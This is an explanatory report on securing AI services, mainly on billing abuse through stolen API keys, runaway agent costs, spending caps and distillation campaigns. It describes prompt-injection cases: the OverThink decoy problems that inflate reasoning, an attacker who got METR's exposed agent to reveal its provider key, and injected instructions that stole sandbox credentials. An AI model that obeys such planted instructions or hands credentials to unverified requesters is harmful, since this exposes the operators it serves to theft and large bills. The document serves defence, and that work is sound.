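An agent can also run up a bill by repeating steps, because each step usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. Suppose the first step sends 3,000 tokens and each later one adds 1,000. Ten steps send 75,000 input tokens, but 100 steps send 5.25 million. On Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, the cost rises from $0.60 to $42 before any discount for cached text. Agents that start other agents multiply the cost. If one agent starts five helpers and each helper starts five more,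 the company pays for 31 agents. Either planted text or an ordinary bug can set this off.

In the fourth route, the provider bears the loss. Someone opens hundreds of accounts to collect free credit, or sells many people access to one flat-fee subscription. Google Cloud gives new customers a $300 welcome credit, so 1,000 fake customers could claim $300,000 of usage at list prices, though serving it would probably cost Google less. According to Google's *Billing* guide for Gemini, new customers have been unable to spend this credit on Gemini since March 2026. Google may also require them to buy at least $10 of prepaid credit. Google doesn't explain the exclusion, but it removes an obvious source of free tokens for resellers.

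A company that offers a free trial of its own LLM service is in the same position as the provider. If the trial includes 100 conversations at five cents each, 10,000 fake accounts could cost the company about $50,000. The company can require a payment card for each trial and set a fixed monthly budget for all trials combined.

### How large the loss can get

For all four routes, the loss at list prices is roughly

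loss = requests per hour × tokens per request × price per token × hours until stopped

Input and output tokens have different prices, so in practice the middle two terms are a sum. Suppose an outsider sends the online shop's assistant 20,000 requests an hour, each with 3,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens. On Fable 5.2, each request costs 5.2 cents, so ten hours cost $10,400. The same traffic costs $130 on Claude Haiku 5.5. If each request instead has 50,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, it costs 56 cents on Fable 5.2, and ten hours cost $112,000.

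A hard cap changes the formula, but providers need time to add up the charges. The most a company can lose is then approximately

maximum loss = cap + (loss per hour × hours of delay)

A Polish taxi dispatch company reported in *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026) that its account received 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes on July 10, at an average cost of 1.3 cents each. At that rate, charges would reach a $250 cap in under two minutes. If the provider took another ten minutes to stop the requests, the company would owe about $1,800 instead of $13,946.

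The table compares four incidents. Jet Night is the mixer that ran up nearly $1 million on one organisation's account. The hourly figures are averages, and the last two columns assume spending continues at the same rate.

| Incident | Loss per hour | Eight hours unnoticed | Ten minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler on Yue's demo | $0.83 | $7 | $0.14 |
| Stolen Gemini key, Mexico | $1,715 | $13,700 | $286 |
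| Polish taxi company | $9,300 | $74,400 | $1,550 |
| Jet Night | $125,000 | $1 million | $20,800 |

A ten-minute delay hardly matters for the slower attacks, but at Jet Night's speed it costs more than many small companies could afford. Attackers can also send short bursts. Business Standard (2026) reports that in May 2026, in a case CrowdStrike investigated, a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At 1.3 cents each, those requests would cost about $2,700, and a cap probably could not respond in time.

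Rate limits can reduce the bill from an attack because the provider can reject a request before running the model. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a developer reports that someone sent more than a billion requests with the developer's key in about a month. Google rejected 99% of them for exceeding the limit, and the rest cost $6,909. If every request had succeeded at the same average price, the bill would have been about $690,000.

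### Making the model think harder

An attacker can also raise the number of tokens per request without sending any requests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for this text as output but often hides it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) used indirect prompt injection to make models reason for much longer and still give the right answer.

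The attack planted a decoy problem in material that the model would read, such as a web page or a code file, with instructions to solve it but leave it out of the answer. The user sees a correct reply and has no reason to complain. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 13 times on one set of factual questions and up to 46 times on another. For coding agents, the maximum was 17 times according to the paper's abstract and 12.7 times according to its introduction. Problems that are hard for people don't always use the most tokens. Three older models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

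The bill rises by less than these multipliers because the company also pays for input and for the answer. If 500 of the 700 output tokens in the shop's typical conversation are reasoning, a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens would raise the conversation's cost on Fable from 5.2 cents to about 95 cents, or 18 times as much. If only one conversation in 20 retrieved the planted text, the shop's total bill would almost double. The shop could easily mistake an increase of that size for growth in business.

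Later work applies the idea to robots, which can read text through their cameras. For a robot, the delay from long reasoning may matter more than the bill. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that text in a scene had to make the task seem to need more thought to reliably cause long reasoning. Combining several kinds of demand worked much better than using single sentences.

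Kumar and colleagues found existing defences largely ineffective or harmful to the model's work. The company can still cap the cost of each request by limiting its output tokens. But a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return an incomplete or empty answer, and the company still pays for the tokens. The company could set the limit at several times its normal usage and record how often conversations reach it.

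### The $82,314 Gemini bill

In the best-known case of a runaway AI bill, somebody used a suspected stolen key to generate text and images, mostly with Gemini 3 Pro, and ran up $82,314.44 in charges on February 11 and 12, 2026. The key belonged to a team of three software developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Gemini. Their daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold. The 455-fold increase given in press reports compares two days of spending with a month's.

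One of the developers asked for help on Reddit, "in a state of shock and panic", according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. By then, the team had deleted the key, switched off the Gemini service, replaced its other credentials and opened a support case. It also reported the crime to the FBI. The developer argued that Google should freeze an account when spending jumps this far above normal. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the team feared paying even a third of the bill could make it insolvent.

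A Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials under the company's shared responsibility model. Google had offered no reduction when the press covered the case, and it is unclear whether it did so later.

Other Reddit users suggested that Google itself had made the key easy to steal. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that for more than ten years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret and instructed them to paste the keys into a web page's public code. Google used these keys only to identify which project to bill.

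Gemini later accepted keys of the same kind. If anyone enabled Gemini in a project that already had a Maps key, that key could also run Gemini unless somebody had restricted it. Google sent no warning. A visitor could then copy the key from the web page, run models at the owner's expense, and read any files the owner had uploaded to Gemini. Leon's team searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem, including some of Google's own.

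Truffle Security, which published Leon's research, sells software that detects exposed keys, but Google's response supports the finding. Google first called the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug in December 2025 and began blocking the exposed keys. It was still working on the underlying cause on February 2, nine days before the theft in Mexico.

None of this shows how the Mexican key leaked. The team denied knowingly exposing it, while others claimed it had appeared in public code. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) lists the case among the consequences of the flaw but offers no evidence that the key was an old public one.

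On June 19, 2026, Google stopped Gemini from accepting keys without restrictions. It also planned to end support for standard keys in September and replace them with a type that works only with Gemini by default. Nine days before the June deadline, an attacker used the Maps key of a family tyre shop in Brazil. A relative of the owner describes the resulting bill of about $14,000 in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*.

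### Who pays

Shared responsibility is a reasonable rule when a customer publishes a secret key despite clear warnings. Only the customer can keep the key out of its code, and refunding every loss would give customers less reason to be careful. The rule is much harder to defend when the customer followed the provider's instructions and the provider later gave the key new powers. Google could have warned these customers or required a new key for Gemini, whereas few customers could have known about the change.

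Google has said publicly that most thefts involve credentials that customers accidentally leaked, and that the problem affects the whole industry. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, Johnson (2026) reports that Rod Danan, who runs an interview-preparation company, had put a Maps key in public code as Google advised. In March, an attacker used the key to generate videos and images, and Google charged Danan $10,138 within minutes. Google found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund, but it reimbursed Danan and another customer after Johnson's story appeared.

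Davies apparently got the charges waived too, after spending several days trying to reach a person at Google. Other customers report less success. The Polish taxi company says one Google team flagged its project for abuse while the billing team found "no evidence of abuse". The customer in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* was still waiting after two months. In the case with a billion requests, Google's support staff said usage generally counts as valid unless an error on Google's side caused it, even if the customer didn't intend it.

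It is hard to tell from these cases how often Google gives refunds, because people who get one quickly have little reason to post about it. Press coverage may have helped Danan, but a company can't count on getting any. It is safer to assume that the company will have to pay any bill run up with its credentials, at least until a dispute ends.

### What the providers will stop

Many of these victims had set some kind of budget. Davies's budget of about $7 only triggered an alert, which arrived the next morning, after the first A$10,000 (about $7,200) had been charged to the credit card. Another A$15,000 was charged while Davies was talking to Google's support staff.

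The controls now available from Google and OpenAI differ in what they stop and how quickly. The table draws on Google's *Billing*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and OpenAI's *Spend limits*.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Studio, project cap | Gemini stops for that project | Delay of about ten minutes; agent sessions and batch jobs can run over |
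| Google, account-wide cap | Gemini stops for every project on the account until the next month | Google sets the amount and raises it automatically |
| Google Cloud, spend cap budget | One service stops in one project | Some delay; customers who buy through resellers can't use it |
| Google, prepaid credit | Every Gemini key on the account stops at a zero balance | The balance can go below zero; automatic top-ups add more money |
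| OpenAI, spend alert | OpenAI sends a message and requests continue | Does not limit spending |
| OpenAI, hard limit | OpenAI rejects requests from the project or organisation | Spending can slightly exceed the limit |

Google introduced the AI Studio project caps on March 16, 2026, about a month after the Mexican theft. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) states that customers must pay for whatever they use during the ten-minute delay.

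The account-wide cap offers much less protection than its starting amount suggests. It starts at $250 a month and rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. After $1,000 in payments and 30 days, it rises to between $20,000 and $100,000, sometimes more. An attacker's spending can count towards these thresholds. Davies' account had a $2,000 limit when the attack began, but Google raised it automatically once the charges passed $1,000. Google has said it will keep automatic increases. A customer's own project cap doesn't rise this way, so the shop should set one even if the account-wide limit looks low enough.

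If the shop lifts a Google Cloud spend cap to restore service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises its amount. An employee who hurriedly lifts the cap during an attack could therefore leave the account uncapped for the rest of the month. Few people should have permission to lift the cap, because an intruder with that permission could lift it too.

Billing screens are a poor way to watch for an attack. Google's cost graphs can take up to 24 hours to update, and the Brazilian family waited ten hours for its billing data. A company can detect a problem faster by counting requests and tokens itself, though it can't count the requests that a thief sends straight to the provider.

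Old settings also need checking. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, quotes earlier guidance under which a project's monthly budget sent alerts but did not stop requests. A team that set a budget under those rules may wrongly believe it has a hard limit.

Companies that use several providers have to repeat this work for each one. Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* points out that each vendor's cap covers only what that vendor bills. Torii sells software for managing company subscriptions, but its point is correct, since three caps of $5,000 allow $15,000 of spending in total. *Surprise AI bills leave AWS and Google Cloud users aghast* (Vigliarolo, 2026) reports that customers of Amazon's cloud have received surprise AI bills too.

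### When the cap causes the outage

A hard cap lets an attacker shut the service down by spending up to the limit. At the rate in the Polish case, an attacker could use up a $250 monthly cap in two minutes. If that happened on the first of the month, Google would block the service for the rest of the month unless someone lifted the cap. Google's account-wide cap is worse in this respect, because abuse of a public demo could also stop the company's internal tools.

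Caps can also fail without an attack. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reports that Google blocked a project for more than 15 hours when its spending was less than half the cap.

The objection is strongest for a company whose customers depend on the model, but many of the victims barely used the services they were billed for. The Polish company had almost no Gemini traffic before or after the attack, and Danan had never used the services on the bill. A low cap would have interrupted almost none of their legitimate use.

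The shop depends on its assistant, so it needs smaller limits that take effect before the cap. It can limit the tokens each customer uses in an hour, the steps an agent takes on one task, and the total spending of customers who haven't signed in. These limits stop one abusive visitor without affecting everyone else. The provider's limit on tokens per minute also helps because it applies to a thief who bypasses the application. Separate projects for the public assistant and internal tools, each with its own cap, would keep an attack on one from stopping the other, provided the account-wide cap is high enough.

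If spending still reaches the cap, the shop has to decide whether to lift it. Suppose an hour without the assistant costs $200 in extra staff time. An attack at the Mexican rate costs about $1,700 an hour, so the shop should leave the assistant off until it has found the cause. If the extra spending is only $50 an hour, the shop can keep the assistant running while it looks for the cause. A help page and a contact form are an adequate fallback for questions about late parcels, but a hospital would need a much better one.

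### A bounded loss

Critics of this priority also argue that a billing loss has a limit, while the harm from a data breach may not. A company can pay a bill or negotiate it down, but it can't make its customers' stolen medical records private again. This is a good reason for a large company with sensitive data to spend far more on preventing breaches than on preventing unexpected charges.

The limit only helps if the company can afford to reach it. For the Mexican team, a third of the bill was about $27,400, or more than 12 years of its normal Gemini spending. A small company without a hard cap could fail because of one night's charges, even if no customer lost any data. Setting a cap also takes so little work that a company rarely has to give up a defence against breaches to do it.

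A large bill may also be the first visible sign of a breach, so a company that receives one should find out what else the credential behind the charges could reach before treating the loss as purely financial.

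## The case against ranking the two families separately

Some of the best-documented attacks involve more than one of prompts, data, credentials and billing, although the usual debate over which to defend first assumes that each attack belongs to a single group. An attacker may start with a prompt, use it to obtain a key and then run up a bill. Critics of ranking the families separately therefore want companies to rank attack paths, meaning the chains of steps from an attacker's first foothold to the harm, or the weak points that several paths share. On this view, the family a step belongs to hardly matters as long as blocking that step stops the attack.

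### METR's stolen key

The clearest example comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (an AI model wrote much of its code), and a fault made the login fail open, letting everybody in when the check broke. The app gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

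The server also held an API key for METR's account with a model developer. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its provider key and got it. They also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server remotely, which would have kept working even if somebody had repaired the app's login.

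Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to publicly available models. METR didn't lose that money, because the developer had given it the credits for free.

The theft averaged about $28,600 a day, which didn't stand out at an organisation that regularly runs huge evaluations. METR's staff were used to odd errors and rate-limit warnings, many of them spurious, and the internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. Because the credits were free, METR had no budget for the thief to exceed. It also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

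METR eventually realised that the extra usage wasn't part of any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It revoked the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the machine. After investigating with an outside consultant, METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

### Where the chain could have broken

The table assigns each step to a family. These classifications, and the controls beside them, are judgements.

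| Step | Family | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the server in public lists | Neither | Keeping the app on a private network |
| Enter through the broken login | Identity and billing | Checking that the app refuses visitors who haven't logged in |
| Ask an agent for the provider key | Input and data | Keeping the key where the agent can't read it |
| Add an SSH key | Identity and billing | Blocking new remote logins, or sending an alert about them |
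| Run models for three weeks | Identity and billing | A spending cap, or an alert on that key |

Some of these labels are debatable. The broken login was an ordinary software fault, which arguably belongs to neither family. METR doesn't say how the attacker added the SSH key. If the agent added it on request, that step was also an attack through the prompt.

If only one control could be chosen, a working login would be the best candidate, because it would have stopped the attacker before any message reached the agent. The researcher could have found the fault by opening the app in a browser without logging in, but only if they had repeated this test after the login check broke.

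Keeping the key away from the agent would have helped almost as much. A gateway on another machine could have attached the key to each request, so the agent would have had no key to reveal. The attacker could still have run models through the open server, but only while it was up and within any limits the gateway set.

Other controls would have done less. A model trained to refuse requests for its key might still reveal it, especially since the agent couldn't tell the attacker from a legitimate user. If the key had expired after an hour, the attacker could have used the SSH login to collect the next one. A $10,000 cap would have stopped the spending after about eight hours at the average rate. But METR's own evaluations probably need a much higher cap, so the researcher would have needed a separate key.

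This chain is a problem for anyone who ranks the families. A company that put prompt injection first might have bought a detector, which could easily have let through a plain question from an apparently authorised user. A company that put credentials first might have scanned its code for secrets and given its staff security keys. Neither of these measures would have helped, because the attacker took the credential from a running server that required no login.

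The weak point was the combination of a public server, an agent and a reusable key. METR addressed that combination by tightening its rules on putting METR credentials on outside machines and by requiring a security review before a researcher deploys a public app.

METR's second incident came in May 2026. After a tip-off, METR watched attackers try stolen passwords, phish its staff and scan its new services. The attackers used AI agents for much of the work and seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. No manipulation of a model was reported. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public viewer for test transcripts. A bug could have revealed unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been there. The attackers probed this opening in passing but apparently never found the bug, which an independent researcher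 reported.

METR now keeps its public applications separate from its internal systems. This separation would limit the damage from either a badly configured database or a deceived agent, so ranking the two families wouldn't help METR decide whether to adopt it.

### Attackers who reuse a path

Other attackers have deliberately used the same method as METR's attacker, who may just have been lucky to find an agent that complied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, labelled GTG-50020, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. The criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, and obtained the credentials it held, including working keys for several model providers.

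GTG-50020 then used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. A later campaign from the same servers attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, repeating one successful attack path with small changes for each target. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. A company that had seen the first attack could have prepared for the rest by studying the whole path, but a general warning about prompt injection would have helped it much less.

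Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to steal production keys from services built on the LiteLLM gateway. The attacker who exploited the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-40217 did not need a prompt, so attacks from both families can target the same gateway. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises companies with a compromised gateway to review every credential, tool connection and downstream service that the gateway could reach.

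Simple arithmetic supports ranking by path. If an attack takes three steps, its chance of success is

P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Halving any one of these factors halves the chance of the attack, so the company can choose whichever is cheapest to halve. This works only if the attacker has no other route.

When a thief can get a key by several routes, defending a step they all share works better than blocking one of them. Suppose the online shop estimates that, in a given year, a thief has a 3% chance of getting its provider key through an injected email, 4% through malware on a laptop and 3% through a flaw in the gateway. The total is about 10%, and a perfect defence against injection would reduce it to about 7%. If the provider instead lets the shop restrict the key to the shop's own servers, and this makes four in five stolen copies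 useless, the chance of a costly theft falls to about 2%.

Attack-defence trees, diagrams that set an attacker's options against the available controls, extend this reasoning to larger systems. But the shop has little basis for any of the three estimates, and a wrong one could lead it to choose the wrong step.

### From a stolen account to the model's inputs

An attack on identity can also become an attack on inputs. Suppose a thief phishes the password of an employee who edits the shop's help articles. The thief adds a false returns policy, or an instruction to send customers to a fraudulent payment page. The assistant reads the planted text like any other article. The shop's records list a trusted employee as the author, and a filter that checks only outside material will miss the change.

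A thief with an administrator's account could do more damage by rewriting the standing instructions or the agent's memory.

This path is modelled on what the accounts can do, not on a recorded attack. METR's attacker had lasting access to a machine that ran agents, but METR reports no tampering with the agents' prompts. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the security company Wiz found that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked working secrets on GitHub. One company's tokens gave access to about a thousand private models. The article describes no tampering, and someone who can read a model can't necessarily change it.

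If the shop's identity team resets the stolen password and closes the case, the false policy stays in place, so somebody also has to check what the account changed. Requiring a second employee to approve edits would make the false policy harder to plant, because the thief would need two accounts.

### Mass copying of a model's answers

A distillation attack, in which someone copies a model's answers in bulk to train an imitation, fits neither family well. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller versions of their own models.

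In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The attackers tried to make Gemini show its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that they wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time. It also points out that people can copy models this way through legitimate access, without breaking in.

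Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of much larger campaigns. The companies allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. That is not much for a busy developer, so a limit on each account might barely slow the copying. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

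Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request looks harmless, and becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

When someone queries a model to train a copy on its answers, an injection detector has nothing to flag, because the model is doing what its maker intended. Controls against stolen credentials don't help either if no credentials were stolen. Copiers use fake accounts to get around limits and regional bans, but they could train on the same answers with genuine accounts, so the fake accounts don't by themselves place the attack in the identity-and-billing family.

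Other campaigns combine attacks from both families. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in that campaign between May and July 2026. The resellers that serve people copying models also use stolen keys, so a company whose key is stolen can end up paying for someone to copy its provider's model, even if it has no model of its own.

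This may have happened after an intruder broke into the hosting platform Railway in October 2026 and took its customers' AI keys. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports Railway's unconfirmed theory that the keys were resold for distillation.

The accusations come largely from the companies whose models the rivals allegedly copied. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. The agencies advise developers to watch prompts, accounts and networks for unusual activity, such as a new account that immediately uses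 its maximum allowance.

Developers already combine these defences. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, account bans and usage caps. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods reduced copiers' data collection by 90% to 99%. That figure covers the methods together, so it doesn't show whether checking requests or policing accounts did more. Some copying may also have moved elsewhere. International Business Times UK cites anonymous sources who say the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models.

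Google considers distillation a risk mainly for model developers and companies that provide models as a service. A shop that rents its model can probably ignore it, since a competitor could rent the same one. A company that sells access to a model tuned for financial analysis has more to lose, and it would need its security and accounts teams to compare what they see.

### Reasons to keep the division

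The practical argument for keeping two families is that different people handle each one. A path like METR's would involve the shop's developers, cloud team and finance team, and could easily end up with no owner or budget. The controls also require different skills. Someone who can test whether a model follows hidden instructions may not know how to restrict a cloud identity.

This is a good reason to assign controls by family, but not to set priorities by family. Whoever is responsible for the provider key can trace it through every system that holds it, while each team keeps running its own controls.

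Defenders of the division also argue that most recorded credential thefts involve no prompt manipulation, so attacks that cross the two families are exceptions. The known cases support this argument. Help Net Security reports that in the thefts Google and Mandiant investigated, attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Anthropic finds that fraudulent resellers most often get access through keys that customers accidentally exposed. It also describes its own case studies as notable and novel, not typical.

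The Railway intruder also broke in without any reported prompt manipulation. iTnews reports that the intruder used an unknown flaw to take a build credential, which an internal system wrongly accepted for other purposes. This exposed Railway's source code, which led the intruder to a badly configured identity setting and then to a machine that could decrypt customers' secrets. Railway would have benefited from studying this path, but every step was an ordinary cloud security problem.

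The claim is still hard to confirm because many thefts have no published cause. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms with security incidents in October and early November 2026. Several were still under investigation, and Wiz had found no common flaw. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode, one of the affected companies, had not disclosed how its attackers got in. Anthropic's list of places where customers expose keys includes chatbots, and some of those keys may have leaked in conversation, as METR's did.

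A proper test would take every key theft that a large provider or insurer handled in a year and record how the thief got the key, including the cases where nobody knows. Suppose that 45 of 100 thefts involved no prompt manipulation, 5 did and 50 had no known cause. The share involving manipulation could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, which is too wide a range to settle the claim. The test should also report results separately for companies that run public agents with access to keys, because their share could be high even if the overall share is low.

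Companies could reduce the number of unknown causes by keeping their agents' conversation logs and planting decoy keys that give no access. If the shop put one decoy in an agent's settings, another in its private code and a third on a laptop, any attempt to use one would show where the thief had found it. An intruder on the server could read the agent's settings directly, so the shop would still need the logs to find out whether the agent revealed the key.

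## What incident data show about frequency and cost

To choose between these priorities on evidence, a company needs to know how often each attack succeeds against services like its own, and what it costs. The frequency is a simple fraction:

yearly frequency = successful attacks in a year ÷ services exposed to them

Three recent sources help estimate the numerator of an incident rate, but none supplies the denominator. OWASP sorted thousands of public incident records for its 2026 list (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis set up fake model servers and logged every request. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) covers the techniques that the security company saw attackers use, mainly on its customers' systems.

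| Source | What it counts | Period | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 6,639 public records of flaws and harms | About a year | Attacks that nobody made public |
| Elzer and colleagues | 290,887 requests to four decoy servers | June 29 to September 20, 2026 | Attacks that need a working model, users or data |
| CrowdStrike | Each technique's share of those it observed | July 2025 to June 2026 | Attacks on other companies, and those visible only in a prompt |

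### How OWASP used its records

OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs (2026), a security vendor that interviewed one of the project's founders, OWASP then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. The classifiers could sort only 6,639 records, because the other 1,075 (14%) lacked detail. Those 1,075 may not be typical, since a victim who never learns how a thief got in will leave a vaguer record than a researcher who reports a flaw.

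The practitioners' vote made up 75% of the final ranking and the incident data 25%. OWASP's project leads chose this split so that "one noisy year of data" could not overturn practitioners' judgement. Prompt injection ranked first because of the vote, and would have missed the top ten on incident data alone.

Prompt injection must have won the vote easily, unless OWASP combined the vote and the incident data in an unusual way. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree, so it would have scored about 2 and taken first place.

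Prompt injection's absence from the top ten means only that at least ten other categories had as many records or more, not that prompt injection is rare. If each record belongs to only one category, prompt injection could account for as few as five records or as many as about 600 (6,639 ÷ 11). The lower ranks may also be unreliable. If the classifiers sorted 5% of the records wrongly, about 330 would be in the wrong category, which could easily reorder the smaller categories.

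OWASP's data don't clearly favour billing attacks either. Help Net Security attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to practitioners' growing worry about costs. The incident data raised the ranking of Misinformation, which was near the top in the records but near the bottom in the vote. Wrong answers often involve no attacker, so one of the most common failures in OWASP's records largely falls outside both families of attack. The choice of sources probably explains part of Misinformation's high rank in the records, because a database of AI harms will contain many cases in which a model was wrong.

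### Can any count refute the defence effect?

OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection by a defence effect: teams fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. The number of public records depends on at least three things:

public records = attempts × share that succeed × share that somebody reports

OWASP attributes the low count mainly to the second factor, taking it as a sign that teams are containing a serious problem. The count can't confirm or refute this, because few attempts or poor reporting would produce the same number. A high count would also suggest that injection is a serious problem, so injection could stay at number one whatever the count was.

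Other data could test this explanation. If it is right, then among companies with similar assistants, those with weak defences should suffer more injections than those with strong ones, and the well-defended companies should have logged many blocked attempts. Successful attacks should also be concentrated where defences are thin. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so successful attacks of this kind should be unusually common relative to the number of assistants that accept such files. If the poorly defended companies had just as few incidents and the well-defended ones had blocked very few attempts, the more likely explanation would be that few attackers try.

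The defence effect OWASP describes does not easily explain Sensitive Information Disclosure. Practitioners rank this risk second, so they presumably defend against it too, yet it also ranks high in the incident data. One plausible explanation is that private data often leaks by accident, whereas injection usually needs an attacker. If so, defensive effort is not the only reason the incident counts for the two risks differ.

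Labelling may also explain the low count for prompt injection. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, began with an injected email and could have ended with stolen files. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably file it under either Prompt Injection or Sensitive Information Disclosure. If classifiers often chose the outcome over the cause, the injection count would be low even without any defences.

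Some evidence of injection comes from outside the public databases. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. That could be a large or a tiny share of the organisations that use such tools, and the figure doesn't separate hidden text that deceived a model from commands that an intruder gave to a tool on a computer they already controlled.

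Even if OWASP is right, the defence effect is a better argument for keeping existing defences than for buying more. If the online shop's current measures already stop nearly every injection, another detector may add little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a company that has just connected its first assistant to customer email, because it doesn't yet have the defences that are supposed to explain the low count.

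### Would a stolen key appear in these databases?

Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, such as those in the LiteLLM gateway, each of which has its own identifier. They don't list an API key that a developer leaves in public code, because that mistake isn't a product flaw. A database of AI harms might also omit the theft of that key, since the model works normally and the harm is a bill. Curators might disagree about whether that is an AI incident or ordinary fraud.

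*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset similar in size to OWASP's, shows how much inclusion rules affect which incidents are counted. According to its description, the dataset accepts real attacks and misuse, published flaws, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and detailed findings from security testers. Every entry needs at least one public link. The $82,314 Gemini theft would qualify because the press covered it, but the dataset would miss a similar theft if the company had quietly negotiated a refund.

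The dataset's sources also include two programs that test models for weaknesses. Each type of test gets its own entry, so an "incident" can be an attack that has had no victims. OWASP may have selected its records differently, but anyone who counts incidents from public sources has to make similar choices.

The number of entries does not equal the number of victims, because the dataset merges reports of the same event. EchoLeak has no known victims and investigators linked the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM to about 2,500 organisations, yet each could be a single entry.

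Model providers have much better records of stolen keys, including which charges customers dispute and which keys they had to block, but they have commercial reasons not to publish them. New laws may not fill this gap soon. A European reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as aimed at other problems.

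### Decoy servers on the open internet

Elzer and colleagues avoided the problem of public reporting by collecting their own data. They imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally. Ollama doesn't require a login by default, so anyone who makes it reachable from the internet may be letting strangers use it. Elzer and colleagues cite a search engine for internet-connected devices that lists nearly 20,000 such servers.

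The decoy, or honeypot, gave realistic replies without running a model. Four copies ran for 84 days, two at a cloud host in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple prompts, such as sums.

The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day. About 79% were queries about which models or software version the server had. Another 19% were text sent to a model, and just over 1% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete one.

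Most of the prompts were tests. Of about 55,800 prompts, 31,703 were arithmetic questions, such as 7 times 8, and many others asked the model to repeat a number or say hello. The visitors apparently wanted to know whether the server worked and how good its model was, as one would expect from people looking for free computing. About 9,600 prompts asked for models hosted in the cloud, which could have cost the owner of a real server money.

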